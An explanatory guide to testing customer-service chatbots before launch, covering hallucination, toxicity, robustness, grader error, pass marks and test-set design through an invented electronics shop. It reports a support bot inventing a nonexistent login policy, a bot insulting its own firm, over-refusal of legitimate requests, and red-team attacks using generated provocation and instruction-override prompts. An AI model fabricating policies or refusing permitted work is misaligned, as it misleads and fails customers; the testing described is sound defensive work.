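# Testing a chatbot before launch: measuring hallucination, toxicity and robustness to changed inputs and context

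## What a validator tests in a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that replies to people in ordinary written language. Most chatbots that companies now offer customers run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Its sentences are fluent but can still be false or insulting. Before launch, validators try to find out how often a chatbot will produce such sentences, and whether its behaviour stays consistent when customers word things differently or the surrounding text changes.

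A tester can compare a tax calculator's result with the one right figure, but can rarely check a chatbot's answer this way. A question about refunds has many acceptable and unacceptable answers, and the chatbot may answer it differently each time because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, make the same point about banks, whose older statistical models produce a label or a number that a tester can check directly.

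In this invented example, an online electronics shop has a support chatbot. Customers ask it about returns, deliveries, warranties and which charger fits which laptop. According to the shop's refund page, customers can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery but must pay the return postage.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

Suppose a customer of the invented shop types, "Can I send back the headphones I got three weeks ago?" The question passes through several pieces of software before a reply appears. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers the usual ones:

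- An input filter screens the message for abusive or sensitive content.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the shop, tells the model what tone to take and which subjects to avoid.
- Retrieval searches the shop's documents and hands the model the passages that seem relevant, here ideally the refund page. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- The model writes a reply.
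- An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it.

Everything the model reads besides the current question is its context: the instructions, the retrieved passages and the earlier turns of the conversation.

Any of these parts can spoil an answer. Retrieval may fetch the warranty page instead of the refund page. An instruction to be brief may make the model leave out the postage. A crude output filter may block harmless advice on how to "kill" a frozen program. A chatbot can therefore perform poorly even when its model has excellent published test scores, which is the main reason for testing the whole application.

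*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, also argues that tolerance for error depends on where an application is used. A hospital, for example, can accept far fewer false statements than an internal helpdesk. A general test of the model cannot account for this difference. IMDA still suggests using the model developer's own test results to judge how likely a given failure is, but warns that fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) can weaken the safeguards that the developer tested.

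IMDA separates output testing, which checks only an application's replies, from component testing, which examines its parts. In component testing, a tester can try one part alone, or switch it off and see how the replies change. This is worth doing even when the replies look good. For example, when asked about refunds, the shop's chatbot might retrieve the warranty page but still correctly answer "30 days" because that is a common refund period. An output test would pass that answer, but if the shop later shortens the period to 14 days, the chatbot may well keep answering "30 days".

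### Who validators are

A validator is a person or team, separate from the builders, who tests a chatbot for failures before release. Banks have long used validators to test the statistical models that help decide who gets a loan and which payments look fraudulent. According to Sudjianto and colleagues, American banks have some of the strictest validation practices anywhere and fully evaluate every model before using it.

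The Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to replace the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need forces a bank to start earlier, the regulators expect it to take more care, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They also hold that the rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit on the organisation chart. This helps a small firm like the invented shop, which has no validation department. A colleague who did not build the chatbot, understands how to test it and can delay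 the launch would meet most of the criteria for effective challenge.

The 2026 guidance does not cover chatbots, since a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. Other supervisors have begun to address them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers customer service among other uses and suggests more independent validation where failure would have worse consequences. The framework does not bind banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI in general.) Singapore's central bank issued guidelines in October 2026 that cover generative AI at all financial institutions. Their oversight and risk-management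 requirements take effect in October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

Other validators come from outside the company. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and its tester had to come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed it. Only five of the 17 applications served external users, according to the AI Verify Foundation, so participants learned more about internal tools than about public chatbots.

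One of the public chatbots tested was AskMax, which answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport Group. The testing firm Prism Eval attacked it with a program that writes prompts meant to provoke bad answers, scores the replies and rewrites the prompts to make them more effective. The airport group and Prism Eval had first agreed on six categories of bad behaviour to look for, including hate and misinformation. Outside testing has since become more formal. In October 2026, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

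### Hallucination, in two senses

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis. This definition combines two failures that a validator needs to check in different ways.

Grounding, which many researchers call faithfulness, is the degree to which the source text supports what an answer claims. If the invented shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her headphones, the answer is poorly grounded because it contradicts the refund page. Factual accuracy is whether an answer is true about the world, whatever text the chatbot was given. Airline safety rules require spare lithium batteries to travel in the cabin, so the chatbot is inaccurate if it tells a traveller to pack a spare power bank in checked luggage, even if the shop's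 documents don't mention the subject.

An answer can pass a grounding check and fail a factual check, or the reverse. Suppose the shop cut its refund period to 14 days last week, but its refund page still says 30. A chatbot answer that repeats the 30 days is grounded in the page but false. If the chatbot adds that wireless headphones work with most recent laptops, that is true, but a strict grounding test counts it as a hallucination because it appears nowhere in the shop's documents. The shop has to decide whether such statements are a problem, preferably before testers start counting hallucinations.

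Validators also need a unit to count, because an answer can be partly right. They often split an answer into claims, short statements that someone can check one at a time. For example, "You can return them within 30 days, and postage is free" might contain a correct claim about the return period and an incorrect one about postage.

A chatbot should decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge or the question lies outside its job, which is called abstention. In IMDA's example, a user asks a retail chatbot whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes, and the chatbot should decline and offer help with something else. Declining too readily is called over-refusal, and it turns away customers with legitimate requests. A test that counted only false statements would miss this problem, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

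### Toxicity, robustness and consistency

Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language, but published tests differ in what they count as toxic. IMDA uses a wider category, "undesirable content", which includes illegal material and breaches of a company's own policies as well as toxic and hateful statements. Sudjianto and colleagues use "toxicity" to mean harmful, offensive or inappropriate content, and stress that in banking even a lapse in professional tone can lose a customer's trust.

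The result depends on which content rule the validator chooses. Suppose the shop's chatbot replies to a complaint with "You should have read the manual before you broke it." A hate-speech test will pass this reply because it contains no slur and attacks no group, but a test for belittling customers will fail it. The violation rate, which is the share of answers that break a stated content rule, therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

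Robustness is how stable a chatbot's behaviour is when the input or the context changes. To measure it, a validator makes a deliberate change, called a perturbation, and compares the answers before and after. For example, the validator might change "Can I send back my headphones?" to "can i retrun my hedphones" and check that the refund period in the answer stays the same. The validator can also keep the question the same and change the context, for instance by adding a page about televisions to the retrieved passages.

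Consistency is how far results agree when someone repeats the same test. Validators need to measure it first so that they can distinguish the effect of a changed input from the normal variation between runs. If the chatbot gives the wrong refund period in two of every ten identical runs, a validator can learn almost nothing about the effect of spelling from a single wrong answer to the misspelled question. IMDA advises repeating at least part of the test, and treats large differences between runs as a sign that the evaluation cannot yet support a confident conclusion.

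### Graders and their mistakes

A grader decides whether each answer is good or bad. It can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier (a smaller program that sorts text into categories), a person, or another language model, called a judge model. A rule can check whether an answer contains "30 days" but will miss "a month". People handle nuance well but are slow. Participants in the Singapore pilot relied most on human review and judge models.

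Graders make mistakes of two kinds, and a single accuracy figure hides which kind dominates. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches. Specificity is the share of good answers that it correctly passes. Suppose that careful human readers go through 200 of the shop chatbot's answers and find 20 with a false claim (the numbers are invented), and that an automatic grader then scores the same 200:

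- It flags 16 of the 20 bad answers, so its sensitivity is 16/20 = 80%.
- It passes 171 of the 180 good answers, so its specificity is 171/180 = 95%.

The grader has flagged 25 answers, of which 16 are real failures and nine are good answers. It therefore reports a failure rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%, and more than a third of its flags are false, even though it caught 80% of the failures and passed 95% of the good answers.

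### Two published procedures

IMDA's Starter Kit divides the work into three steps. IMDA based it on the experience of more than 30 companies that took part in the pilot's real-world testing, and on comments from more than 60 in a public consultation.

In the first step, *Identify*, the tester lists what people will ordinarily use the application for and asks which of five risks arise there: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to override the safety measures. The tester gives the most attention to risks with legal or reputational consequences. Before seeing any results, the tester also sets the pass marks, the scores that the chatbot must reach for release. In the *Test* step, the tester examines the application's outputs and then its components. In the *Assess* step, the tester compares the scores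 with the pass marks, traces the causes of failure, and tests again after repairs. The kit covers applications that produce text. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that Singapore launched a separate kit in October 2026 for AI agents, which also carry out actions.

Sudjianto and colleagues, who work mostly at the software company H2O.ai and the bank Wells Fargo, wrote their procedure for banks and concentrated on chatbots with retrieval. A fixed collection of documents limits what the chatbot should talk about, which makes a systematic test feasible. They set out seven steps:

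1. Define the model's purpose and the limits of its task.
2. Identify the ways it could fail, including failures that would bring trouble with regulators.
3. Develop varied test cases, with stress tests that use ambiguous, hostile or out-of-scope questions.
4. Choose metrics whose results a person can explain.
5. Automate the testing, so that it covers far more questions than people could write and mark by hand.
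6. Calibrate the automatic scores against human judgments on a sample of answers.
7. Identify the weak areas, and use them to guide repairs, safeguards and monitoring after launch.

Human-Calibrated Automated Testing (HCAT) generates questions from the document collection, scores the answers automatically and adjusts those scores to match human ratings.

The two procedures follow much the same order but differ in their use of judge models. Sudjianto and colleagues object that a judge model may share the misconceptions of the model it is marking, and that a bank would struggle to explain the judge's verdicts to a regulator. They prefer scores that measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, or whether one text logically follows from another. IMDA accepts judge models as a supplement to human experts, and the AI Verify Foundation calls them necessary because human review alone cannot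 keep up with the volume.

The worry about shared misconceptions is serious, especially when the judge and the chatbot run on the same model. HCAT's alternative is only partly transparent. A validator can trace a low score to a particular sentence, which is useful when dealing with a regulator, but the score comes from a trained neural network whose workings are hard to inspect. Like any other grader, it has a sensitivity and a specificity, and measuring them requires a sample of answers that people have marked.

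## Which failures drive users away, and where to set the pass mark

Before setting a pass mark, a validator needs some idea of how much harm each kind of failure does. Some harms are obvious, such as a refund that the shop has to honour or a customer who burns her hand after following bad advice about a battery. The number of customers lost is harder to estimate, because people who say they will leave may stay, and others leave without saying anything.

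### The Cursor case

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI-powered code editor from the start-up Anysphere, found that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. When one of them asked customer support about it, a chatbot called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, which did not exist. According to eWeek, the reply called one device per subscription "a core security feature".

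The story spread quickly among developers, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*, Fortune). The cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for the bot's "incorrect response" and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. The correction took three hours, according to CX Network.

Nobody outside the company knows how many people left. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" without giving a number, while eWeek and CX Network describe threats to cancel. Users also had several grievances: the logouts, a rule that would have made the editor far less useful to anyone with two computers, and a support agent with a human name that turned out to be software. Someone who cancelled on hearing of the rule did so because they believed the chatbot. That should worry a validator, because a false statement about a company's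 terms can lose a customer who never learns it was false and so never complains about it.

One customer told Goldman that she had stopped using the product for a different reason. An error would not clear, and support sent her the same canned reply several times without fixing it.

### What people say they will do

*The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a shop much like the invented one. Participants imagined buying a small rice cooker, read its product page and asked a chatbot three questions. The researchers had written the chatbot's replies in advance. Some participants saw two false statements, including the promise of a free blender worth 999 yuan, and others saw six, including a capacity of 16 litres instead of 1.6.

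In the first experiment, 236 participants rated service quality at an average of 5.48 out of 7 with two false statements and 2.73 with six. When a supposed human agent then sent an apology and corrections, the ratings were 5.77 and 3.87. A second experiment, with 364 participants, suggested why the correction helped only partly. It eased people's frustration but did little for their discomfort at having trusted a source that turned out to be wrong.

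These effects are large, but they come from ratings by people playing a role, who could not switch to another seller. Every participant also saw at least two false statements, so the experiments cannot show the effect of the first one alone. Participants could check the chatbot's answers against the product page, whereas a real customer often asks because she doesn't know the answer.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which studied how people react to chatbots' apologies, comes a little closer to measuring future behaviour. After a hallucination, about 15% of responses mentioned changing how the person would use AI, and about 18% expressed distrust. After an ordinary factual error, both figures were about 9%. A fifth of the responses to the hallucination accepted that AI makes mistakes.

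The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. That figure may overstate how many would actually return. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest dealings with customer service if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one. Part of the gap may come from companies that had no chatbot to offer, but Gartner advises managers to allow for the difference between willingness and use. The 27% could also be too low, since customers who say they would not try a chatbot again may well do so when the wait to speak to someone by phone is long.

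### What people do

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour directly, using ChatGPT logs donated by 36 undergraduates. The logs contained 10,536 messages written between December 2022 and January 2024, and the researchers compared what happened in each student's chats one week with how much the student used ChatGPT the next. Wrong or inconsistent answers predicted less use the following week, as did replies in which ChatGPT stated a limitation instead of attempting the task. The association was slightly stronger for stated limitations (a coefficient of −12.0, against −9.4 for wrong answers).

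Over the longer run the pattern reversed, and both kinds of failure were associated with a longer time before a student stopped using ChatGPT altogether. Ammari and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT repairing its mistakes. Students tended to come back when it admitted an error and corrected it, and to leave when it could not. In one 91-turn debugging conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns but never produced working code, and the student gave up.

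The transcripts make this explanation plausible, but the result could also simply reflect heavy use. Students who use ChatGPT heavily see more errors because they see more answers, and they are also the least likely to quit. A sample of 36 is too small to separate the two explanations. The students were also using early versions of a general assistant, so the result may not apply to a shop's chatbot, whose users can easily switch to a competitor.

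Logs also record only what people typed, not what they gave up on. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported how their own conversations with language models had turned out. They counted 30% of conversations with follow-up questions as failures, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. One failed conversation looked productive in the transcript and had a positive rating, and only the participant's note on the outcome revealed the problem. Another participant "got frustrated" and fell back on simple tasks that ChatGPT did well, so a count of active accounts would not have shown a loss.

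### Refusals lose users too

Making a chatbot decline whenever it is in doubt may leave users less satisfied. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how often an assistant refused and whether it explained itself. In every group that met refusals, participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. Where refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

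Tuning a chatbot by customer satisfaction can favour false answers over refusals, because a customer who doesn't notice that an answer is false has no reason to mark it down, while everyone notices a refusal. A shop that followed its ratings would end up with a chatbot that invents a refund period instead of saying it can't find one. The limit on false statements therefore has to be based on the harm they do, and refusals need a separate limit.

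Some refusals are also absurd. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, recalls that a chatbot at the bank Virgin Money objected to the word "Virgin".

It is still uncertain how many users a refusal drives away. *RAW* (2026) proposes a way to find out from a company's own chat logs. For each conversation, the analyst records whether the model refused, what the request was about, and whether the user then sent another message. The content of the request matters because people who ask for risky things may behave differently from other users whether or not the model refuses. The method measures only whether users leave a conversation, not whether they close their accounts. Even leaving a conversation is ambiguous for a support chatbot, because a customer who stops replying after a refusal may have given up or may have phoned instead.

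### Whether toxic language makes people leave

In January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot called itself useless, wrote a poem about its own shortcomings and told a customer that it worked for "the worst delivery firm in the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). The incident was clearly embarrassing, but it is hard to estimate how many customers DPD lost because of it.

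Many researchers have scored offensive text with Perspective API, a tool built by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". If such comments did drive users away, a toxicity score would also roughly predict departures.

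Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested something close to this premise. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without telling them. The average toxicity of the text this group saw fell by 73%. Their time on Facebook also fell, by 9.2% or 1.3 minutes a day, and they spent more time on other sites where the extension hid nothing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the main findings in a May 2026 revision.

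People may be drawn to toxic posts without liking them. In a companion survey experiment with 4,120 participants, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also found some evidence that people wanted higher pay to read hateful posts again, but not merely profane ones.

Two much larger trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, had partly similar results. In the second, reported in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) used Perspective's toxicity score to decide which posts to hide. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but there was no significant change in how often people visited or how much they posted. The studies disagree about whether hiding toxic posts reduces use. Jigsaw's premise suggests that people would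 stay longer once the posts were gone, but they did not in either study.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, conclude that Perspective's definition of toxicity treats a reaction that varies between readers as if it were a property of the text. They also point out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone would leave.

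The experiments weaken Jigsaw's premise that toxic comments drive people away, but they don't refute it. Jigsaw's definition concerns leaving a discussion, while the experiments measured time on a whole platform, and a reader can leave one ugly thread and open another. The people most bothered by toxic posts may also have quit Facebook before researchers could recruit them.

The social feed experiments are less informative about a chatbot's own replies. Someone reading a feed is mostly watching strangers quarrel and may stay out of curiosity, whereas a rude support chatbot insults the customer herself, in the company's name, while she is trying to get her money back. Longer conversations don't benefit the shop either, since they often mean the problem is still unsolved. The experiments don't justify tolerating rude replies, but they are a reason not to treat a toxicity score as a forecast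 of lost customers. The shop does better to decide which kinds of remark it won't accept from its chatbot, and to set its limit on those.

### Turning harm into a number

The evidence on why users leave is too weak to set pass marks on its own, so IMDA starts from severity and likelihood. Severity depends on whether a bad answer could damage someone's health or prospects, whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether the public uses the application, and what other systems it connects to. Likelihood rises when no person checks the output, when there is too much output to review, when users can type whatever they like, and when the tasks are complex. The invented shop's chatbot serves the public without supervision and accepts free text, so it starts with a high likelihood of failure, even though most of its mistakes would do little harm.

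For ordinary mistakes, simple arithmetic turns this into a limit:

highest acceptable failure rate = failures the company can put right in a month ÷ questions of that kind in a month

Suppose the shop expects 6,000 questions a month about returns, refunds and warranties, and its staff could put right 60 wrong answers by honouring what the chatbot promised. The limit is 60/6,000 = 1%. With 600 such questions a month, the same staff could handle a failure rate of 10%, though the shop might reasonably refuse to go that high. The calculation also assumes that affected customers contact the shop, and the Cursor case shows why some won't.

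This calculation doesn't work for severe harm, such as burns, because no monthly number of cases is acceptable. Here IMDA recommends hard gates, which are limits that the company will not negotiate. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the test should find no failures. A single failure blocks release until the builders have repaired the fault and the chatbot has passed a new test. Regulations can also impose fixed limits. A clean result shows only that the builders have dealt with the known cases, and the chatbot may still fail on one that nobody thought to include.

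Between these extremes, a company often has no obvious number to aim for and can use a comparison instead. IMDA lists several:

- **Human staff.** If the chatbot takes over work that people did, it should do the work at least as well. The comparison is fair only if staff answer the same questions and the same graders mark both sets of answers.
- **The previous version.** A new version should be at least as safe as the old one. This catches deterioration, but it lets a poor chatbot pass if its predecessor was just as poor.
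- **The base model.** The finished application should be at least as safe as the model underneath it. This shows whether the builders have weakened the model's safeguards, but not whether it knows the shop's refund period.
- **Similar applications.** A company can compare its chatbot with competing products, although most public rankings still cover models and not whole applications.
- **A quick trial.** For a new kind of application, a small first test can suggest a realistic limit.

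The quick trial is the weakest basis for a limit, because one drawn from the chatbot's own scores tends to reflect what it can already do rather than what customers need.

Whatever the basis for the marks, fixing them before testing makes people debate what they would accept before they know who will benefit from the answer. Once a chatbot has scored 96% and the launch date is near, a pass mark of 95% starts to seem sensible. IMDA allows later changes if the company states a reason. A company may tighten a mark if the harm proves worse than expected, or relax one if it has added another safeguard. For example, the shop could accept more mistakes about chargers if its checkout page began warning customers about incompatible ones.

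### The 95% default in Litmus

Litmus is a testing service that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built for other public bodies. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies in areas such as security, specialised advice and political content. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, but an agency can change that threshold.

IMDA reasons that most users mean no harm and will make at most a casual attempt to derail a chatbot, which the chatbot should resist. A few users are skilled and motivated, so the prompts include some harder attacks. The remaining 5% allows for failures because no application can withstand every inventive attack. Even within that 5%, some failures are serious enough to need investigation and repair whatever the overall score, such as a single piece of harmful specialised advice or a single answer that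 could mislead citizens.

The 95% pass mark makes sense only together with its prompts, which are all attempts to provoke the chatbot. If an agency ran all 1,600, the default would permit 80 unsafe responses. Suppose that 200 of the invented shop's customers try to provoke its chatbot each month. At a 5% failure rate, ten of them would succeed. If the same rate applied to the 6,000 ordinary questions about refunds and warranties, 300 customers a month would get a wrong answer. A company that copies the 95% without using a similar test may set a standard that is far too lax.

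### Pass marks for the invented shop

The shop expects 20,000 questions a month, of which 18,000 are legitimate requests within the chatbot's job. Before testing, the validator and the manager of customer service agree on these marks (all the figures are invented):

| Failure | Most the shop will accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice about batteries or mains electricity | None: hard gate | Someone could be injured |
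| A slur, threat or sexual remark, even under provocation | None: hard gate | The shop will not have this said in its name |
| A false statement about returns, refunds or warranties | 1% of answers on these subjects | Staff can put right 60 a month |
| A false statement about a product | 3% of answers about products | Staff make mistakes in 3% of their answers to the same questions |
| A belittling reply to an ordinary customer | 0.5% of answers | Staff do this in 0.5% of their chats |
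| Any other breach of the content rule under provocation | 5% of provocations, and no more than the base model | The Litmus default, plus a check on the builders' changes |
| Refusal of a legitimate request | 5% of legitimate requests | Staff can take on 900 extra conversations a month |

The limits on false statements also apply to misspelled and reworded questions, because a customer who types badly still needs the right refund period.

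The over-refusal mark includes requests that the chatbot passes to staff. A handover is still much better than a refusal with no further help. In Gartner's survey, 87% of customers called access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service. But each handover takes staff time, and the 900 conversations are the most the shop's staff can handle.

Meeting one pass mark can make another harder to meet. Suppose the builders' first version makes false statements in 1.8% of its answers about refunds and warranties, and refuses 3% of legitimate requests. They instruct it to decline whenever the retrieved page leaves any doubt. False statements fall to 0.7%, well within the limit, but refusals rise to 9%, which would send 1,620 customers a month to a staff that can take 900. The second version would pass if the only limit were on false statements, but it fails the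 limit on refusals, so the builders have to find out why the retrieved pages so often leave doubt. The cause may be as simple as a refund page that retrieval fails to find.

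## Building the test set and choosing its size

A pass mark of 1% on refund questions means little until the validator decides which questions to ask and how many. The shop's own documents are a natural starting point, because they set out what the chatbot should know. HCAT, a procedure Sudjianto and colleagues designed for banks, generates questions from such documents in five steps.

### Generating questions from documents

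1. Embed the documents. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. HCAT uses models whose training pulled similar texts together and pushed unrelated ones apart, or models that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Send it back within 30 days" and "our refund period is one month" should get similar numbers, though they have no words in common.
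2. Reduce the dimensions. An embedding often has hundreds of numbers, and grouping algorithms may work less well on such long lists. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens them by keeping the few directions in which the passages differ most. An alternative called UMAP tries to keep close neighbours together while preserving the overall layout.
3. Cluster the passages into topics. With k-means, the validator chooses the number of topics, and the algorithm places that many centres so that the squared distances from the passages to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible. DBSCAN looks for dense regions instead. It needs no fixed number of topics, and treats isolated passages as noise.
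4. Sample within each topic. The validator draws passages from every topic separately, either in proportion to its size or with extra weight for important or frequently raised topics.
5. Have a language model write the questions. The model receives the main facts from a sampled passage, with instructions to vary the format and difficulty. Some questions ask for one fact, while others require reasoning or information from several documents. A relevance score then helps to select which questions to keep.

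The weights chosen in the fourth step matter a great deal. Suppose the invented shop has 1,000 passages, of which 800 describe products, 150 cover deliveries and 50 cover returns, refunds and warranties. A proportional sample of 400 would include only 20 passages from the last group, although a third of the shop's legitimate requests concern those subjects. The validator would do better to weight the sample by how often customers ask about each subject, and to add more questions where a mistake is expensive.

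Oversampling a topic distorts the overall failure rate, so the validator has to weight the results back:

overall failure rate = sum over all topics of (topic's share of customers' questions × failure rate on that topic)

If the chatbot fails 4% of 200 refund and warranty questions and 1% of 200 other questions, its raw failure rate is 2.5%. Refund and warranty questions make up a third of what customers ask, so the weighted failure rate is 1/3 × 4% + 2/3 × 1% = 2%.

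### Where generated questions fall short

The quality of the sample depends on the quality of the topics. If the validator sets too few topics in k-means, it may merge warranties with returns, and the sample could then contain plenty of passages on returns and hardly any on warranties. DBSCAN may treat a one-page battery recall notice as noise because it resembles nothing else in the collection, and a validator who samples only within topics will then never test it. Topics also group passages by subject, while dangerous content can be spread across many subjects. A charging warning, for example, may be one line on each of a hundred product pages. A person should read several passages from each topic, check that they belong together, and sample the noise as if it were a separate topic.

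Generated questions are also likely to be tidier than real ones. Given the refund page, a model might write, "Within how many days of delivery may a customer return unused goods?" A customer is more likely to type "its been crackling since tuesday do i get my money back or what". The model's question repeats the page's words, which makes retrieval easy, but the customer's repeats almost none of them, and the right answer may be on the warranty page.

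A model that writes questions from a passage also tends to write only ones the passage answers. These questions don't test whether the chatbot abstains when it should, and they seldom contain a false assumption, such as a customer's belief in a 60-day guarantee. HCAT's relevance filter could also discard the vague questions that most resemble real messages. HCAT's formats include multiple-choice questions, but IMDA warns that testing a conversational chatbot with only these gives meaningless results.

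Telling the model to write like a hurried customer helps, though the questions it produces are still imitations. The validator can measure how much the tidiness of generated questions matters by collecting about a hundred real messages, generating questions on the same topics, and comparing the chatbot's failure rates on the two sets.

### What else the set needs

Real messages are the best guide to common questions, but a new chatbot has few of them. Most participants in the Singapore pilot had little historical data, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), and several made up for it with realistic synthetic data. For instance, the tester of a road-safety chatbot had a language model write questions from the chatbot's source document. The invented shop has no chatbot logs, but it has years of customer emails, which the validator can use after removing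 names and addresses.

Search queries are another substitute. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test of seven AI products, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which come from real searches, though people may write longer messages to a chatbot. They also asked some questions in Spanish, which revealed a difference that an English-only set would have missed. On voting, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

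Logs are a poor source of rare questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no such request, even though a bad answer to one could do serious harm. The validator therefore has to write high-stakes questions, with help from subject experts. For the shop, these would cover swollen batteries, damaged mains plugs and refund promises that the shop would have to honour.

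Some out-of-scope questions should sound as if they are in scope. IMDA's example is a flight-booking application asked to book a hotel or cancel somebody else's ticket. The shop's validator might ask the chatbot to cancel a neighbour's order. Other questions should fall within the chatbot's job but have no answer in its documents. KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, creates such cases by removing facts from the knowledge base one at a time, then checks whether the model still tries to answer. To catch over-refusal, the set also needs legitimate questions that look suspicious. It also needs provocations to test the limits on offensive replies.

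For each question, the validator records the acceptable answer or refusal, the passage that supports it, and the topic, so that testers can later break down the results by topic. IMDA suggests a small trial before the full run. A trial of 20 questions could reveal that the answer key still lists a 30-day refund period the shop has since changed, before the team runs all 2,000.

### Custom sets and public benchmarks

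A public benchmark is a ready-made set of test questions, usually with answers or marking criteria. It saves work and allows comparison with other chatbots. Participants in the Singapore pilot rarely used one except to test for harmful content in applications that served outside users. That exception is sensible because almost any shop would find a slur unacceptable. No public benchmark is likely to include details specific to this shop, such as its refund period.

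A public test set may not be enough, even for hostile prompts. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks facts and possible scams. Its tester, Advai, began with public sets, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another, to see quickly how the service handled attempts to override its instructions. Advai then wrote 386 prompts that used role play, doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. According to IMDA's account of the test, such context-specific prompts are essential for finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate.

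Public questions can also leak into training data, because benchmarks circulate on the web, often with their answers, and developers train models on web text. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to handle a similar question. A shop that buys access to a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can change the names and numbers in some public questions and see whether the score drops. A steady score doesn't rule out leakage.

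A custom set starts out private but can leak to the builders. If they see every failed question, they may add instructions that fix the chatbot's answers to those exact wordings and little else. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes, which is a good way to catch new faults. For the release decision, the validator should also hold back some questions that the builders have never seen.

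### Testing the version that customers will use

The quickest way to run thousands of questions is often through a developer interface (API), which lets a program send them straight to a model. But that model may lack the instructions, retrieval or filters in the chatbot that customers use.

The election test led to a dispute over this. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Gardner reports that one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable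 results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible because the election safeguards Anthropic lists include directing people to accurate voting information, and losing that could well produce more wrong answers. But if the web version gave comparable results, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. The nonprofit could answer the objection only because it had also tested the web version, which is the one voters use.

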